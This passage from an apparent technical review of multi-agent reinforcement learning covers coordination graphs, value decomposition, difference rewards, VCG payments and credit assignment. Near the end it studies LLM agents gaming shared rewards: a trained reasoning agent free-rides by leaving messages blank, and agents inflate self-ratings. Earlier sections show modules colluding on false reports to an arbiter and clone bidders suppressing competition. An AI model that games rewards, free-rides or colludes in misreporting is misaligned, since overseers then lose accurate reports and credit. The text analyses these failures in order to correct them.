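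Here Qᵢ is the payoff from component i's action alone, Qᵢⱼ is the payoff that i and j share, and the sum covers the messages from i's other neighbours. Each message gives a number for each of the receiver's possible actions. That number is the highest total payoff that the sender's side of the graph could get if the receiver took that action. At the end, each component adds its incoming messages to its own payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

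On the chain of three, component 2 receives 4 from component 1 and 1 from component 3 for action 0, a total of 5. For action 1, it receives 3 from component 1 and 5 from component 3, a total of 8. These totals are the same as in variable elimination. On any graph without cycles, the messages stop changing after a limited number of rounds, and the components can use them to find the best joint action if there is only one. If several joint actions tie for best, the components also need a consistent way to break ties.

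On a graph with cycles, a message can travel round and return to its sender, which then counts the same payoff again. Suppose three components form a triangle, and each pair earns 1 if both choose action 1 and nothing otherwise. If all messages start at zero, each message after one round is 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1. The numbers are 1 and 2 after two rounds, 2 and 3 after three, and they keep growing. The growth is harmless here because the gap between the numbers stays at 1 and every component correctly chooses action 1. In other graphs, the components' choices may never settle, or may settle on a poor joint action.

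A common remedy, described in *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020), is to subtract the average from each message before sending it. In the triangle, this keeps every message at −0.5 and 0.5. Messages often converge with this correction, but they are not guaranteed to.

Each round of max-plus takes time proportional to the number of edges, and the components can stop after any round and act on the messages they have. Variable elimination gives no answer until it finishes. Choudhury and colleagues used max-plus inside a planner that simulates possible futures before each decision. On a standard benchmark, the planner performed at least as well with max-plus as with variable elimination, and ran much faster. The max-plus version also scaled to drone-delivery problems too large for the other planners.

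### Learning the local payoffs

The components can learn their local payoffs from experience. In Guestrin and colleagues' method, they use variable elimination to find the best joint action in the next state, then compute a single Q-learning error for the whole team. Each component uses that shared error to correct its own payoff. This correction doesn't require information about how the other components represent their payoffs, so one can use a neural network and another a different kind of model. As with most forms of Q-learning that approximate their values, the payoffs are not guaranteed to converge.

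Learning a separate payoff for each pair of agents requires a lot of experience. In one StarCraft II scenario that Böhmer and colleagues mention, each unit has 13 actions, so a pair has 169 combinations, and the pair tries only one of them at each step. Their method uses the same neural network for all pairs, so each pair can learn from the others' experience. It was the only method they tested that solved the harder versions of a hunting task in which agents have to attack together.

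Payoffs for pairs of components cannot represent every problem. Suppose three components each choose action 0 or 1, and they earn 1 if an even number of them choose 1 and nothing otherwise. Adding the rewards for the four joint actions with an even number of 1s and subtracting the rewards for the other four gives 4. If the reward were a sum of payoffs that each depend on at most two components, the result would be 0, because changing the remaining component's action switches a payoff between being added and being subtracted without changing its value. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that some problems need payoffs for larger groups. The number of possible groups and the size of each payoff table both grow quickly with group size.

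### Value decomposition

Messages take time, and some teams cannot communicate at all while they act. *Value decomposition* moves the coordination into training. The simplest version, the value decomposition network or VDN, approximates the team's action value as a sum with one term per component:

Q_tot(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

Each term depends only on one component's action and observations, so this is a coordination graph without edges. If each component takes its own highest-valued action, the result is the joint action with the highest total. Ten components with five actions each therefore need to check only 50 values in total.

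All the components share one reward during training, whereas in Q-decomposition each component learns from its own. After each step, the training algorithm computes the Q-learning error for Q_tot and adjusts all the individual terms to reduce it.

Separate choices are correct only if combining each component's best action gives the best joint action according to Q_tot. This is the *individual-global-max* condition, or IGM. A sum always satisfies it, and so do many other functions. *QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with

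Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), where ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The condition on f means that raising any individual value can never lower the total. The function is a neural network, called a mixer, whose weights cannot be negative. A second network sets these weights from the state of the world, so the mixer can combine the same individual values differently in different situations. The team needs the mixer only during training, and *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that it uses only the components' action values, not their observations or internal workings.

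Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an individual value in such a system only ranks the component's actions. It does not predict reward, because training corrects the total and never compares an individual value with a reward of its own. If a component's value for an action is 6, a designer cannot conclude that the action will earn a reward of 6.

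### The climbing game

Value decomposition can fail even with two components, one shared reward and no hidden information. In the climbing game, one component chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is row 1 with column 1. But early in training, both components explore by acting almost at random. The average rewards for the three rows are then −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so the row component learns to prefer row 3. The column averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so the column component learns to prefer column 3, and together they earn 5.

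In *relative overgeneralisation*, a component judges an action by its average result across the partner's actions, so a safe action looks better than one that would be excellent with the right action from the partner. Böhmer and colleagues compare it to two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. Attacking together would succeed, but each hunter learns from attacking alone that attacking leads to injury.

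More experience with a random partner does not help, because the averages are accurate. Row 1 becomes the best choice only if the partner chooses column 1 more than 61% of the time, assuming it splits the rest equally between the other columns. The threshold for the column component is 65%, so neither component has a reason to switch first.

The components can still improve on 5 by adjusting to each other. If the column component stays with column 3, the row component can raise the reward to 6 by switching to row 2. The column component can then raise it to 7 by switching to column 2. This is an equilibrium, but its reward is 4 points below that of the best one.

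In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on this game, 30 times each. Two methods that used a single controller to choose the joint action consistently reached the reward of 11. Of the methods that gave each component its own policy, one always ended at 7 and another often did.

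VDN did no better than 6. If all nine cells occur equally often, the best additive approximation to the table assigns −9.2 to the cell worth 11, because row 1 and column 1 both have low averages. The best VDN run assigned it −8.95. QMIX found the best joint action in a few unusual runs, but even the best of these badly misestimated the other cells, assigning about −9.5 to the cell worth 7. A coordination graph with an edge between the two components could represent the game exactly, because it can store all nine rewards separately.

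### Repairs in series and in parallel

The same researchers use a maintenance problem to show which kinds of task suit value decomposition. Two machines have broken down, and each has its own component that decides whether to repair it. Repairing machine 1 costs 1, repairing machine 2 costs 2, and a system failure costs 10. A series system needs both machines to work, while a parallel system needs only one.

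| Machines repaired | Series system | Parallel system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −10 | −10 |
| Only machine 1 | −11 | −1 |
| Only machine 2 | −12 | −2 |
| Both | −3 | −3 |

The best choice is to repair both machines in the series system and only machine 1 in the parallel system. But in both systems, an additive model trained equally on all four combinations learns that repairing machine 1 improves the result by 4 on average and repairing machine 2 improves it by 3. Both components therefore choose to repair, which costs 3 instead of 1 in the parallel system.

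QMIX's mixer cannot represent the parallel system exactly either, because a monotonic mixer has to rank component 1's actions in the same order whatever component 2 does. In the parallel system, that order changes. Repairing machine 1 improves the result from −10 to −1 if machine 2 stays broken, but lowers it from −2 to −3 if machine 2 is working again.

In the parallel system, QMIX can rank the best joint action, repairing only machine 1, first if its mixer gives the same value of −6 to the two combinations in which machine 1 stays broken. Bhustali and colleagues' conclusion that neither VDN nor QMIX can represent this action is therefore too strong. QMIX can also find the right choice in the series system, even though that table breaks the monotonic condition too, because a single repair there wastes money.

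Whether training finds that solution depends on the data. If all four combinations are equally common, the approximation with the smallest squared error instead gives −2 to every combination with at least one repair, and both components choose to repair. A ranking that puts repairing only machine 1 first has the smaller error only if the team tries each combination that leaves machine 1 broken less than one-sixteenth as often as each of the others. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) builds on a related idea by giving promising joint actions more weight in training.

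The main experiments in the maintenance study used four machines that wore down over time. Each component could repair its machine, inspect it or do nothing. The researchers compared each method's best result with a near-optimal plan by a central controller. On average, the methods in which the components chose separately cost 0.3% more than the central plan in the series system and 10.3% more in the parallel system, where one working machine was enough. In the parallel system, QMIX cost 12.5% more and VDN 15.4% more. All the methods beat the best simple inspection schedule, which cost 39% more.

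Missing information explains only part of this loss. In the parallel system, one method cost 6.8% more than the central plan even though every component had all the available information about the four machines and only had to choose its own action. The central plan maintained the two machines that were cheapest to repair and let the other two fail, while this method's best policy maintained only one. Another method came within 6.3% of the central plan's cost. It learned to repair the first two machines on separate five-step cycles, although neither component had access to a clock or the other machine's condition. The study could not measure the loss in larger systems because the near-optimal central plan could be computed for at most four machines.

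### Mixers with fewer restrictions

A value decomposition can satisfy IGM without being monotonic. Baisero and colleagues give a simple formula that covers every function with this property. Its simplest version is

Q_tot(a) = b + w(a) Σᵢ [ Qᵢ(aᵢ) − max Qᵢ ], with w(a) > 0.

The term in brackets is zero if component i takes its best action and negative otherwise. If every component takes its best action, the total is b. Any other joint action has a lower total. The positive weight w(a) determines how much lower, and it can differ between joint actions.

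This is enough to represent the parallel repair system exactly. Let component 1 value repairing at 0 and doing nothing at −1, and let component 2 value repairing at −1 and doing nothing at 0. Set b to −1, the result of repairing only machine 1. To match the other results, the weights must be 2 for repairing both machines, 9 for repairing neither, and 0.5 for repairing only machine 2. All three are positive, so the components can choose separately and still make the best choice. The climbing game also has an exact solution of this form.

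The resulting method, QFIX, adds a small network for w and b to an existing model such as VDN or QMIX. Baisero and colleagues tested it on nine StarCraft II battle scenarios, with teams of 5, 10 or 20 units and five training runs per scenario. It improved on both VDN and QMIX. It also did at least slightly better overall than QPLEX, an earlier method that can represent all IGM functions, and its training was more stable. Representing more functions did not require a larger mixer. In one scenario with 20 units per team, the VDN-based version's mixer had 138,000 parameters, compared with 201,000 for QMIX and 882,000 for QPLEX.

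A team that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. In the climbing game, the weights can describe the whole table correctly only once both components rank their first action highest, and relative overgeneralisation initially pushes them away from that ranking. QFIX removes the mixer's limits, but the team still has to try good combinations often enough to discover them.

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, remove the restriction on the mixer altogether. An unrestricted mixer can learn the true reward of every joint action even when the individual values rank the wrong actions first, because it can use those values merely to identify which action each component took. Components that each chose their highest-valued action would then miss the best joint action. Hu and colleagues argue that this rarely happens if the team mostly takes the actions it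 currently prefers during training and only occasionally tries others.

They tested this on two games with three actions per component. In one of them, the rewards were:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Row B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Row C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

QMIX settled on the safe action, C, for both components, with a reward of 10. The unrestricted version learned the whole table correctly and chose A for both, with a reward of 12. It also did better than QMIX and QPLEX on several StarCraft and simulated football tasks. But in those larger tests it also had a different learning target and an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from removing the restriction.

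The evidence for the method is experimental, because the mathematical argument for it has a flaw. Hu and colleagues claim to prove that solutions with perfect predictions but wrong individual rankings are unstable, so that training moves away from them. But training reduces a weighted sum of squared errors, which is never negative and equals zero at any solution with perfect predictions. No change can reduce it further, so reducing the error does not move training away from these solutions.

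### What independent choice can achieve

Gupta, Hare and colleagues argue that better mixers cannot solve the whole problem, because the components still act independently after training. In their example, exactly two of five drones must climb to a high altitude to relay messages. If each drone climbs with probability p, the chance that exactly two do so is

10 p² (1 − p)³.

This is highest at p = 0.4, where it equals 10 × 0.16 × 0.216 = 34.6%. A central controller could succeed every time.

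The 34.6% limit applies to identical drones that have no way to tell themselves apart, so all five climb with the same probability. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the other three never do, the team succeeds every time, and the drones still choose independently. Giving each drone a number and a fixed role, a simple kind of convention, removes this limit.

The same reasoning applies whenever the components share a reward and have the same information. At least one joint action is then as good as any random mixture of joint actions, and each component can carry out its part if they all break ties in the same way. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that planning over joint actions preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions each agent will select.

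*Action-Graph Policies* proves that independent policies can be suboptimal, but the proof has a related weakness. It uses a game in which two components earn 1 if both match a hidden coin. Independent components succeed at most half the time, while a policy that sees the coin always succeeds. But a central controller that also couldn't see the coin would succeed only half the time too. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of seeing the coin and doesn't show that choosing separately makes the components do worse.

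Choosing independently lowers performance when the right joint action depends on information that the components hold separately. In the main experiment of Gupta, Hare and colleagues, six components each received a random private signal between 0 and 1, which could represent a drone's battery level. The team succeeded only if the two components with the highest signals acted and the other four did not. Fixed roles rarely work here, because any given pair has the two highest signals only one time in 15. If each component acts when its signal is above two-thirds, the team succeeds 32.9% of the time. Gupta, Hare and colleagues treat this as the upper limit for all independent policies, although their calculation again assumes that every component uses the same rule.

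An Action-Graph Policy creates a node for every possible action of every component and combines it with what that component has observed. A neural network passes information among all the nodes and gives each component a summary. Each component then uses its summary and its own observation to choose an action. The components act at the same time, without seeing one another's final choices.

The paper's summary reports success rates of 80–95% on such coordination tasks, compared with 10–25% for other methods. In the detailed results for the task with six signals, Action-Graph Policies succeeded 95.7% of the time, while the other methods ranged from 23.2% (QMIX) to 45.0%. Much of this difference arises because the new method combines all six signals before any component acts, while a component trained with VDN or QMIX sees only its own signal. When the researchers removed the links between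 different components' actions, the success rate fell to about the level of the independent methods.

The comparison with deep coordination graphs is more informative, because in that method the components also exchange messages before acting. The method scored 45.0%, the best of the older methods. Gupta, Hare and colleagues attribute its score above the 32.9% limit to chance and the effects of training, but the messages are a simpler explanation, since the limit applies only to components that do not communicate.

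Payoffs for pairs are in principle enough to solve this task. Suppose the total payoff is the sum of the signals of the components that act, minus a large multiple of (number acting − 2)². The total is then highest when the two components with the highest signals act. Expanding the square gives terms that each involve at most two components, so a coordination graph can represent the total. The older method's low score therefore probably comes from difficulty learning suitable payoffs, or from errors in max-plus on a graph with cycles, rather than from a limit on what pairs can represent.

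## Rewards and payments that align local choices with the whole

The drones and the repair components each worked for a single shared reward. When components have their own objectives, their separate choices can waste value even if they all have full information and make no mistakes. Suppose ten components each need a channel to send data. A private channel costs its user 1. There is also one shared channel, which slows down as more components use it, so it costs each of its k users k/10.

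If all ten components use the shared channel, each has a cost of 1 and the total is 10. No component gains by switching to a private channel, because its cost would still be 1. With k components on the shared channel, the total cost is k²/10 + (10 − k), which is lowest at k = 5, where it equals 2.5 + 5 = 7.5. But this even split is not an equilibrium, because a component on a private channel could cut its cost from 1 to 0.6 by joining the five on the shared channel.

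### The price of anarchy and potential games

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 10 / 7.5, or 4/3. It is also an equilibrium for nine components to use the shared channel, because the tenth has a cost of 1 either way, but the total cost is then only 9.1. In games like this one, with any number of components and channels, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2 if each channel's cost grows linearly with its number of users. It can be much higher if costs rise more steeply.

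The channel game is also a *potential game*. This means that a single function, the potential, tracks every component's incentives: whenever one component changes its choice, its own cost and the potential change by the same amount. With k users on the shared channel, the potential is

Φ(k) = (1 + 2 + … + k)/10 + (10 − k).

A component that gives up its private channel to become the k-th user changes its own cost by k/10 − 1, and Φ changes by the same amount. Every switch that lowers a component's own cost therefore also lowers Φ. There are only finitely many combinations of choices, so if the components make such switches one at a time, they must eventually reach an equilibrium. The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every game in which players choose among shared resources, with costs that depend on the number of users, has a potential.

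The potential differs from the total cost. Φ is 6.5 with five users and 5.5 with nine or ten, so selfish improvements lead away from the best split. A designer can correct this by changing the components' rewards so that the system objective becomes the potential.

### Difference rewards

One way to do so is to pay each component the system objective minus what the system objective would have been without that component:

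Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ).

Here G is the system objective, a is the joint action, and a₋ᵢ is the joint action with component i removed. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called this the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man learns what the world would be like if he had never lived. It is now usually called the *difference reward*.

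Component i's choice does not affect the subtracted term, so changing that choice changes the component's reward Dᵢ and the system objective G by the same amount. A component can therefore raise its own reward only by raising the system objective.

In the channel game, the k-th component to join the shared channel raises the channel's total cost from (k − 1)²/10 to k²/10. The increase of (2k − 1)/10 is the component's own cost of k/10 plus the extra 1/10 it causes for each of the other k − 1 users. If each user is charged this increase, a fifth component joins because its charge of 0.9 is less than the private channel's cost of 1, but a sixth would be charged 1.1 and stays away, so the only equilibrium now has five users on the shared channel.

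Wolpert and colleagues tested difference rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors was worth y·exp(−y/6), which is highest with six visitors and close to zero when the bar is packed. The agents learned from one of three rewards: the total value of all the nights, an equal share of the value of the night they attended, or the difference reward.

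Equal shares add up exactly to the system objective, but they gave the worst results, which declined over time. The shared total and the difference reward both led to the best outcome, but the agents needed 6,500 weeks with the shared total, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. When only one night of the week counted, they needed 1,250 weeks with the shared total, five times as long. One agent's effect on the shared total is hard to detect among the effects of 167 others, and the difference reward removes most of that noise by subtracting its second term.

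After 2,000 weeks with the difference reward, a typical week had six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 crowded into the seventh. An agent that moved from the crowd to one of the six-agent nights would get an equal share of about 0.31, but its difference reward would be −0.03 because its arrival would lower that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. It therefore stays where it is. The total value was 13.05, compared with 6.01 for the shared total after the same number of weeks and 3.25 for equal shares. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) reported further improvements from refined versions of the reward.

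Wolpert and colleagues conclude that a system with aligned rewards cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons, in which each component's pursuit of its own reward leaves all of them worse off. But the alignment holds only when one component changes its action at a time. In the climbing game, two components can get stuck at a reward of 7 when 11 is available, whether they receive identical rewards or difference rewards, because reaching 11 requires both to switch together.

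### What the counterfactual requires

To compute a difference reward, a designer has to evaluate the system objective for a joint action that never happened. This was easy in the bar problem, where an agent needed only the attendance on its own night. It is harder when one component's action affects what others do later. Suppose drone 1 sends a message that leads drone 2 to a better position. If the designer removes drone 1 from the calculation but leaves drone 2 in the better position, drone 1 gets no credit for the message.

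Wolpert and colleagues' solution is to remove everything the component affects, including drone 2's later movements, by setting it to a fixed value. The resulting history may be physically impossible, but nobody has to simulate how the world would have developed. However, the more the designer removes, the closer the difference reward comes to the shared reward, with all its noise.

Missing observations can also misalign a component's reward. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer consider a component that leaves out whatever it cannot observe. Suppose five components already use the shared channel, but a sixth detects only three of them. It computes a marginal cost of 0.7 and joins, although the true marginal cost is 1.1. Estimating the missing information is usually better, but the reward is then aligned only as far as the estimate is accurate.

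Agogino and Tumer also show that dividing credit among one agent's successive actions is a version of the same problem. They treat the decision in each state as a separate component, and removing a decision ends the episode at that point. The difference reward for a decision is then the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, as in Monte Carlo estimation, a standard single-agent method.

When contributions overlap, a designer can instead add the components one at a time and credit each with what it adds to those before it. These credits always sum to the total. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) use this method to optimise each agent's policy in turn. They prove that the team achieves at least half of the best possible reward if each agent moves independently of the others and extra agents bring diminishing returns. The team's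 reward can be close to that minimum. Suppose drone 1 can watch area A, with 11 objects, or area B, with 10, while drone 2 can watch only area A. If drone 1 chooses first, it takes area A and drone 2 adds nothing, so the team observes 11 objects instead of 21.

### Counterfactual baselines

Rather than removing a component, a designer can compare its action with the other actions it might have taken. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes an "aristocrat" utility, which subtracts the average result over the component's possible actions. COMA, a method for training several agents that appeared in 2018, applies a similar idea to action values:

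Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Q(s, a₋ᵢ, b).

A central critic, needed only during training, estimates Q for joint actions. The *counterfactual baseline* for component i is the average of Q over the actions b that i could have taken, weighted by their probabilities under its policy πᵢ, with the other components' actions held fixed.

Suppose the column component in the climbing game chooses column 3, and the row component is equally likely to choose any row. The rewards for the three rows are 0, 6 and 5, so the baseline is their average, 3.67. Row 3 gets credit of 1.33 and row 2 gets 2.33. Under the shared reward, row 3 would have earned 5, which doesn't show that row 2 was better.

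The baseline does not depend on the component's action, so it reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. For the same reason, it does not prevent relative overgeneralisation. If the column component acts at random, the row component still learns to prefer row 3.

Value decomposition instead assigns credit through the mixer that combines the components' values. *QLLM* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned mixer with code, written by a language model, that sets each component's weight according to the state. This method did better than the alternatives on standard benchmarks and had fewer parameters to train. But the weights can take any value, including negative ones, and a component with a negative weight would lower the team's total by choosing its own highest-valued action.

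### Payments for truthful reports

Difference rewards require the designer to be able to calculate the system objective. When only the components know their own values, the arbiter has to ask them, and they may gain by misreporting. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies this problem in a company whose head coordinates several divisions. Giving every manager a share of total profit aligns their interests, much as a shared reward does, but it does not distinguish managers who performed well from those who performed badly. Paying only those who make the right decision requires the head to know which decision was right.

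The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, instead charges each component for the loss it causes the others. The arbiter chooses the action with the largest reported total. Component i then pays the highest total that the others could have had without it, minus the total they get from the chosen action. In the delivery robot's table, route A wins with 22, and the payments are:

| Module | Others' best total without it | Others' total on route A | Payment |
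|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12 (route B) | 2 | 10 |
| Safety | 21 (route A) | 21 | 0 |
| Battery | 21 (route A) | 21 | 0 |

Speed gets a value of 20, pays 10 and keeps 10. The 10 it keeps equals its difference reward, because the best total is 22 with Speed and 12 without it. Speed's report cannot change the 12, so Speed does best when the arbiter maximises the true total, and an honest report leads the arbiter to do that.

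Without payments, Safety could obtain route B by reporting a value of 30 for it. Under VCG, Safety would pay 21 − 7 = 14 if it made that report. Its true value for route B is 6, so it would end up with −8 instead of the 1 it gets from route A. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, credit William Vickrey with showing in 1961 that a pricing rule can make truthful reporting a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the others report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns rules without payments.

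For software modules, a payment can be a deduction from the reward used in training. Groves notes that the compensation can serve as an indicator of success instead of money, so the amounts do not have to add up to any particular sum. The values still need a common unit, and the arbiter has to solve the whole decision again for each component, leaving that component out. This takes little computation for three routes but can take a great deal for a large team.

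The mechanism protects against one false report, but not against two that support each other. Suppose Safety and Battery each report 21 for route B and leave their other values unchanged. Route B wins with a total of 1 + 21 + 21 = 43. Without Safety's report, route B would still win by 22 to 21, so Safety appears not to affect the outcome and pays nothing. The same is true of Battery. Each gains 5, while the true total value of the chosen route falls from 22 to 13.

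Neither module can gain by breaking the agreement, but each depends on the other to keep it. If Safety went back to reporting 6, route B would still win, and Battery would pay 14. A single component could avoid this risk by entering the mechanism under two names. The reliability of VCG therefore depends on how well the designer knows which components are separate and whether they can coordinate.

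### Auctions for the right to act

Payments can also pass between components over time. In John Holland's bucket brigade, a learning method from the 1980s, the components are simple rules, each with a stock of credit called its strength. Rules that fit the current situation bid part of their strength for the chance to act. The winners pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them, and any reward from the environment goes to the rules active when it arrives. Over many runs, credit flows back to the rules that made later success possible.

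Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, turned this into a market with stricter property rights. One component at a time owns the right to act. It buys that right from the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and sells the right to the next owner. Trades neither create nor destroy money. Components that lose money disappear, while rich ones can produce new variants. A component survives only if it earns enough reward directly or leaves the world in a state that others will pay more for.

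The price carries the same information as an action value. Suppose the final step of a task earns 10, earlier steps earn nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If buyers compete until the right to take the final step sells for 10, the right to take the step before it is worth 9, and the right to take the one before that is worth 8.1. In general, the right to act is worth the immediate reward plus γ times the next sale price. This is the Q-learning target with the next sale price in place of the maximum next action value.

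If winners pay what they bid, they profit only by bidding less than the right to act is worth to them. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A component's bid then determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best strategy is to bid what the right is worth to it.

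The price can still be too low. Suppose a component can lead the system to state X, where one bidder values the right to act at 10 and the next at 4, or to state Y, where two bidders both value it at 6. The component is paid the second-highest value, which is 4 in X and 6 in Y, so it chooses Y even though X is worth more to the system. Chang and colleagues solved this by giving every component a clone. Two bidders then value the right at 10 in X, which raises the price there to 10. They showed that, with clones, the best policy for the whole system is an equilibrium of the components' bidding.

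But the clones have little reason to compete. If one stays out, the other pays 4 instead of 10. The one that stays out loses nothing, since it would have had to pay 10 for something worth 10. *Bidder collusion* (2006) proves that a cartel can eliminate competition among its members in second-price auctions even if it cannot control their bids. The designated winner bids its full value, so a member that defied the cartel could win only by paying at least that much. In first-price auctions, such a cartel cannot eliminate all competition, because the designated winner has to bid low to profit, which lets other members outbid it.

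### Language models that stop contributing

The same problem of credit arises when developers train several language models as a team. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) catalogues 84 works on such systems and related topics. Only two assigned credit to individual messages, and only one of those estimated what would have happened with a different message. The collection is selective, so the counts do not measure the whole field, but they suggest that most training still assigns credit more coarsely than message by message.

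An agent can share in a reward it did little to earn when the reward signal is coarse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors, a second carries out the reasoning, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer. They measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of its messages and checking how much the predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero as training continued. It often left its messages blank or just summarised the plan, so the planning agent did nearly all the work.

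Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the conversation. If two conversations both reach the right answer, each turn in a two-turn conversation gets twice as much reinforcement as each turn in a four-turn one. An agent that contributes nothing tends to make conversations shorter, so training reinforces this behaviour.

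Their formula gives short conversations an advantage only when the conversations succeed. When both answers are wrong, the penalty is divided by a smaller number of turns, so the penalty for each turn is larger. This contradicts their claim that short conversations have an advantage in that case too.

Their remedy removes the division, rewards messages that influence the next step, and trains the reasoning agent to discard earlier work when a fresh start would help. With a model of 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was:

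| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two agents, prompted but not trained together | 50.2% |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0% |
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1% |
| Two agents, trained with the remedy | 58.4% |

After training with ReMA, the pair thus performed worse than a single agent. On the Olympiad problems, the full remedy scored 52.3%. Restoring the division lowered accuracy to 47.9%, and removing the reward for influence lowered it to 45.3%. That reward is an imperfect measure of contribution, since a message can also influence the other agent by misleading it. The reward for a correct final answer has to counteract this.

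### Removing an agent or replacing a message

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward directly. Its system has a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which answers. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the Thinker gets 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, −1 for turning a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 if it doesn't change whether the answer is right. The Solver needs a different signal, because without the Solver there would be no answer to score.

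With one training algorithm, this method improved accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four base models. Results on other problem sets were mixed. On AMC23, one model gained 10 points and another lost 12.5. With a different algorithm, one model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Generating the Solver's solo answers also took extra computation.

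Li and colleagues argue that their credit discourages free-riding because a redundant Thinker earns nothing. But they also prove that subtracting the solo reward leaves the average direction of the Thinker's learning unchanged. A shared reward reinforces a redundant message and its alternatives equally, so the effects cancel out over many attempts. The main theoretical benefit is therefore less noise in learning, provided the solo reward is a good baseline.

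In another system that was tested, the agents rate themselves and each other. A high rating brings an agent extra reward if the final answer is right and an extra penalty if it is wrong. This discourages agents from overrating themselves when their team is usually wrong, but an agent whose team is right more than half the time can still gain by doing so. The ratings can change the reward only slightly, which limits the harm from inflated ratings.

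Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the particular message it wrote. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one message and lets the rest of the team continue from there. Suppose one version of a plan leads to the right answer in three of four continuations and another in one of four. Each version's credit is its success rate minus the other's, so the first gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the second gets −0.5. In a physical environment, the designer would have to restore the world to its earlier state before trying each continuation. A team that communicates only through text can restart from its log, provided the log contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts.

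Chen and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of alternative messages with a reference based on 16 new continuations for each message. Their method, C3, used four continuations and had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same data predicted the value of each message without running it and had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference.

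C3 also trained better teams. A pair of agents built on a 4-billion-parameter model scored 82.8% on MATH500 when trained with C3, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave every message in a run the same score and 69.3% for one with a central critic. These figures are averages over five training runs with a 512-token limit. With a 2,048-token limit and a different set of benchmarks, C3 improved on the untrained pair by 2.3 points on average and the critic-based method by 1.2, with only one training run each.

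Credit is harder to assign in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the opening messages in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. In the longest chain, the choice of opening message made so little difference to the final answer that four continuations were too few to reveal it.

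### Paying to help a partner

Even with accurate credit, an agent may leave useful work undone if it bears the cost and others get most of the benefit. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested it with a game in which an agent can either do its own task for a reward of 0.35 or pay a fee k to discover a danger that threatens its partner. In one experiment, the partner's behaviour was fixed so that the team succeeded only if the agent paid for the information. Success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. Paying therefore benefited the agent only if

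α > 0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.10, the threshold is 0.45. An agent with a share of 0.40 would lose 0.05 by helping, although the team as a whole would gain 0.55.

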